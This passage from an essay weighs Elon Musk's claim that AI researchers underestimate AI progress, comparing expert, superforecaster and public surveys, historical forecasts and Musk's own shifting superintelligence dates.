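The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of how large that mistake was. If the benchmark has a slope of 3 (an invented value), going from 14 to 33 percent takes about 0.37 units of capability. GPT-5 was 1.05 units ahead of GPT-4 and came out 29 months later. At that pace, 0.37 units is about ten months of progress. Misjudging the speed of AI by that much would be a real error, but it wouldn't show that the experts couldn't conceive of a better program. This is also only one benchmark, and a company can raise its score on a particular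 test by training on similar problems. A score of 33 percent also doesn't show how far machines could surpass the best human programmers.

AI experts don't seem unusually slow to anticipate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters, who are skilled generalists, and 2037 among the public. Portfolio reports a similar pattern across the institute's other questions, where the public expected less progress than experts did 71 percent of the time. Musk also said in Shanghai that the public underestimates AI, and the surveys support that claim better than his claim that researchers do.

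*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study on whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave this a median chance of 20 percent, compared with 8 percent among superforecasters. If specialists were generally unable to imagine rapid progress, we would not expect them to give the higher figure.

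Readers can also misjudge experts by misreading what they said. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported that experts gave a 23 percent chance to a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. According to a discussion below *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, it later corrected the wording: the average expert had predicted that 23 percent of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. These statements are very different, because someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23 percent of her colleagues to call it rapid.

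### Forecasts that came too early

Researchers in 2019 had good reason to distrust bold forecasts, because many earlier ones had failed. In 1965, I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist by the end of the twentieth century. That year Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines could do any work a man can do. Both experts greatly overestimated how fast AI would develop.

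People were extrapolating from past progress before computers existed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams noticed in the early 1900s that coal production kept doubling, and derived a general law of accelerating progress from it. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

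Forecasts have sometimes moved later even while AI was improving quickly. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for the arrival of "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026, and in July 2026 it was August 2028. The question requires one system to pass a fixed set of tests, so AI could improve greatly at other tasks without bringing that date closer. Still, the people who came to expect a later date followed AI closely and had no obvious reason to feel threatened by it.

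### Musk's own forecasts

Musk has given several dates of his own since 2024.

| When he said it | What AI would surpass or master | By when |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Any one human | The end of 2025 |
| January 2026, at Davos | Any one human | The end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| July 2026, in The Economist | All humans combined | In about five years |
| 31 August 2026, on X | Everything digital | The end of 2027 |

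The first deadline passed, and at Davos a few weeks later Musk still placed the event in the future. In April 2024 he had placed it about 20 months away. In January 2026 he placed it 11 to 23 months away, so by his own account it was hardly any closer.

The four forecasts also describe different achievements. An AI could do every digital task without being able to repair a tap. When Musk announced in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, he did not identify the system. It is hard to tell whether a forecaster was right when he changes what he is predicting and also decides when it has happened.

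Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of such forecasts, offered Musk a bet and wrote about Musk's predictions again in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (September 2026). A bet would be useful even if neither man changed his mind, because they would first have to agree on which tasks count, who judges them and whether the AI must beat an average specialist or the best one alive. Musk has not specified any of this in his public forecasts.

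If AI surpasses every individual human in 2027, Musk's 2024 forecast will have been about two years too early, and the 2019 survey's date of 2060 will have been 33 years too late. That would count considerably in Musk's favour, but his earlier failed forecasts should count too, because someone who keeps predicting that an event is imminent will be nearly right when it happens. The researchers also gave a range, and in the 2023 survey they put a 10 percent chance on human-level AI by 2027, so they did not rule out so early a date.

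Musk also has a financial interest in predicting early dates, because he founded the AI company xAI in 2023. This explains his recent forecasts better than it explains his 2019 remark, which predates the company, but it doesn't make any of the forecasts wrong.

All four forecasts are about when AI will pass some threshold. Even if every one came true, AI might be only slightly better than people, and researchers who doubted a vast gap could still be right.

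### How expert opinion changed

Researchers have long been able to imagine dangerous machines. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, published in 1973, which asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, but most of the others called it substantial.

Musk's accusation would have fitted better in 2006. That year, many prominent AI researchers attended a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, where 123 people voted on the earliest date by which machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 41 percent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent chose "never", though some who chose "never" may have been thinking of feelings or consciousness rather than performance.

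By 2023 some of the best-known researchers were warning the public. In May many of them signed a Center for AI Safety statement on the risk of extinction, and Hinton left Google the same month. Fisher and Severini quote Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who told the US Congress that public discussion often treats human-level AI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while scientists and engineers at the big technology companies pursue it "as an entirely serious goal".

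Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and AI companies in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers agreed that AI could in principle improve itself, but those at universities were more sceptical than those at the leading companies that this would lead to explosive growth. The difference could arise because company researchers see unreleased systems, or because people who expect explosive growth choose to work where they think it will happen, but 25 interviews are too few to tell.

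Employees of AI companies now expect far more from AI than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of Anthropic's staff think AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. More than half of the staff also expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, while only 5 percent of American workers expect this of their own jobs. The staff have chosen to work at an AI company and would profit from its success, so they are not typical of researchers. But people too proud to accept that a machine could match them would be unlikely to say that AI will be able to do most of their work by 2030.

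Some evidence does suggest that researchers have underestimated AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers to name an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over. More of them named jobs in computing and mathematics than any other kind, and those are now among the fields where AI has advanced furthest. Pride could explain the choice, although researchers may also have reasoned that people would need to keep working on AI until it could do everything else.

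Some people at the leading companies now go well beyond what the surveys suggest. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that "we're in the early stages of the singularity" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). He was introducing a lecture he gave to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in October 2026. Meta's Alexandr Wang, as mentioned earlier, doubts that people could keep control of a vastly more capable machine. Both men have clearly considered superintelligence, though both work for companies that benefit when people believe that AI is about to change everything.

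Researchers elsewhere are more divided. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined superintelligence as a system that considerably exceeds the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields. About 6 percent said it already exists, 21 percent expected it in six to ten years, and 13 percent thought it might take more than 25 years. Only 4 percent said that AI matching a well-trained person across many tasks could never exist, though 52 percent thought it would need a fundamental breakthrough. The poll was small, and people interested in the topic were probably more likely to answer. Even allowing for this and the different questions, the results differ strikingly from the 2006 vote.

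Most of the shift in dates came after ChatGPT and GPT-4, when people had much better evidence of what AI could do. Researchers then brought their date forward by 13 years within about a year. Musk could see this as proof that he was right and they came round too late, but people whose doubts came from pride would be expected to resist such evidence. Researchers' view of the gap changed much less. The median chance of vastly better machines within 30 years rose from 50 to 60 percent between 2016 and 2022 and then stayed there, so ChatGPT apparently led researchers to expect human-level AI sooner, but not to expect it to go further.

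Fisher and Severini offer another explanation for the remaining doubts. They argue that people who disagree about the future of AI often agree about the technology but differ over broader questions that technical knowledge doesn't settle, such as whether progress tends to accelerate and how far ahead anyone can predict it. Hinton similarly attributes the dispute over whether AI will turn out well or badly to temperament, and describes himself as "mildly depressed". A researcher who thinks new technologies usually level off may be wrong about AI, but both she and Musk are relying on views of history that others can dispute.

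The accusations against researchers have also changed since 2019. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reported that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the industry had not internalized the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Unlike Musk, the researcher accused people who could imagine a far smarter machine, and were trying to build it, of taking the consequences too lightly.
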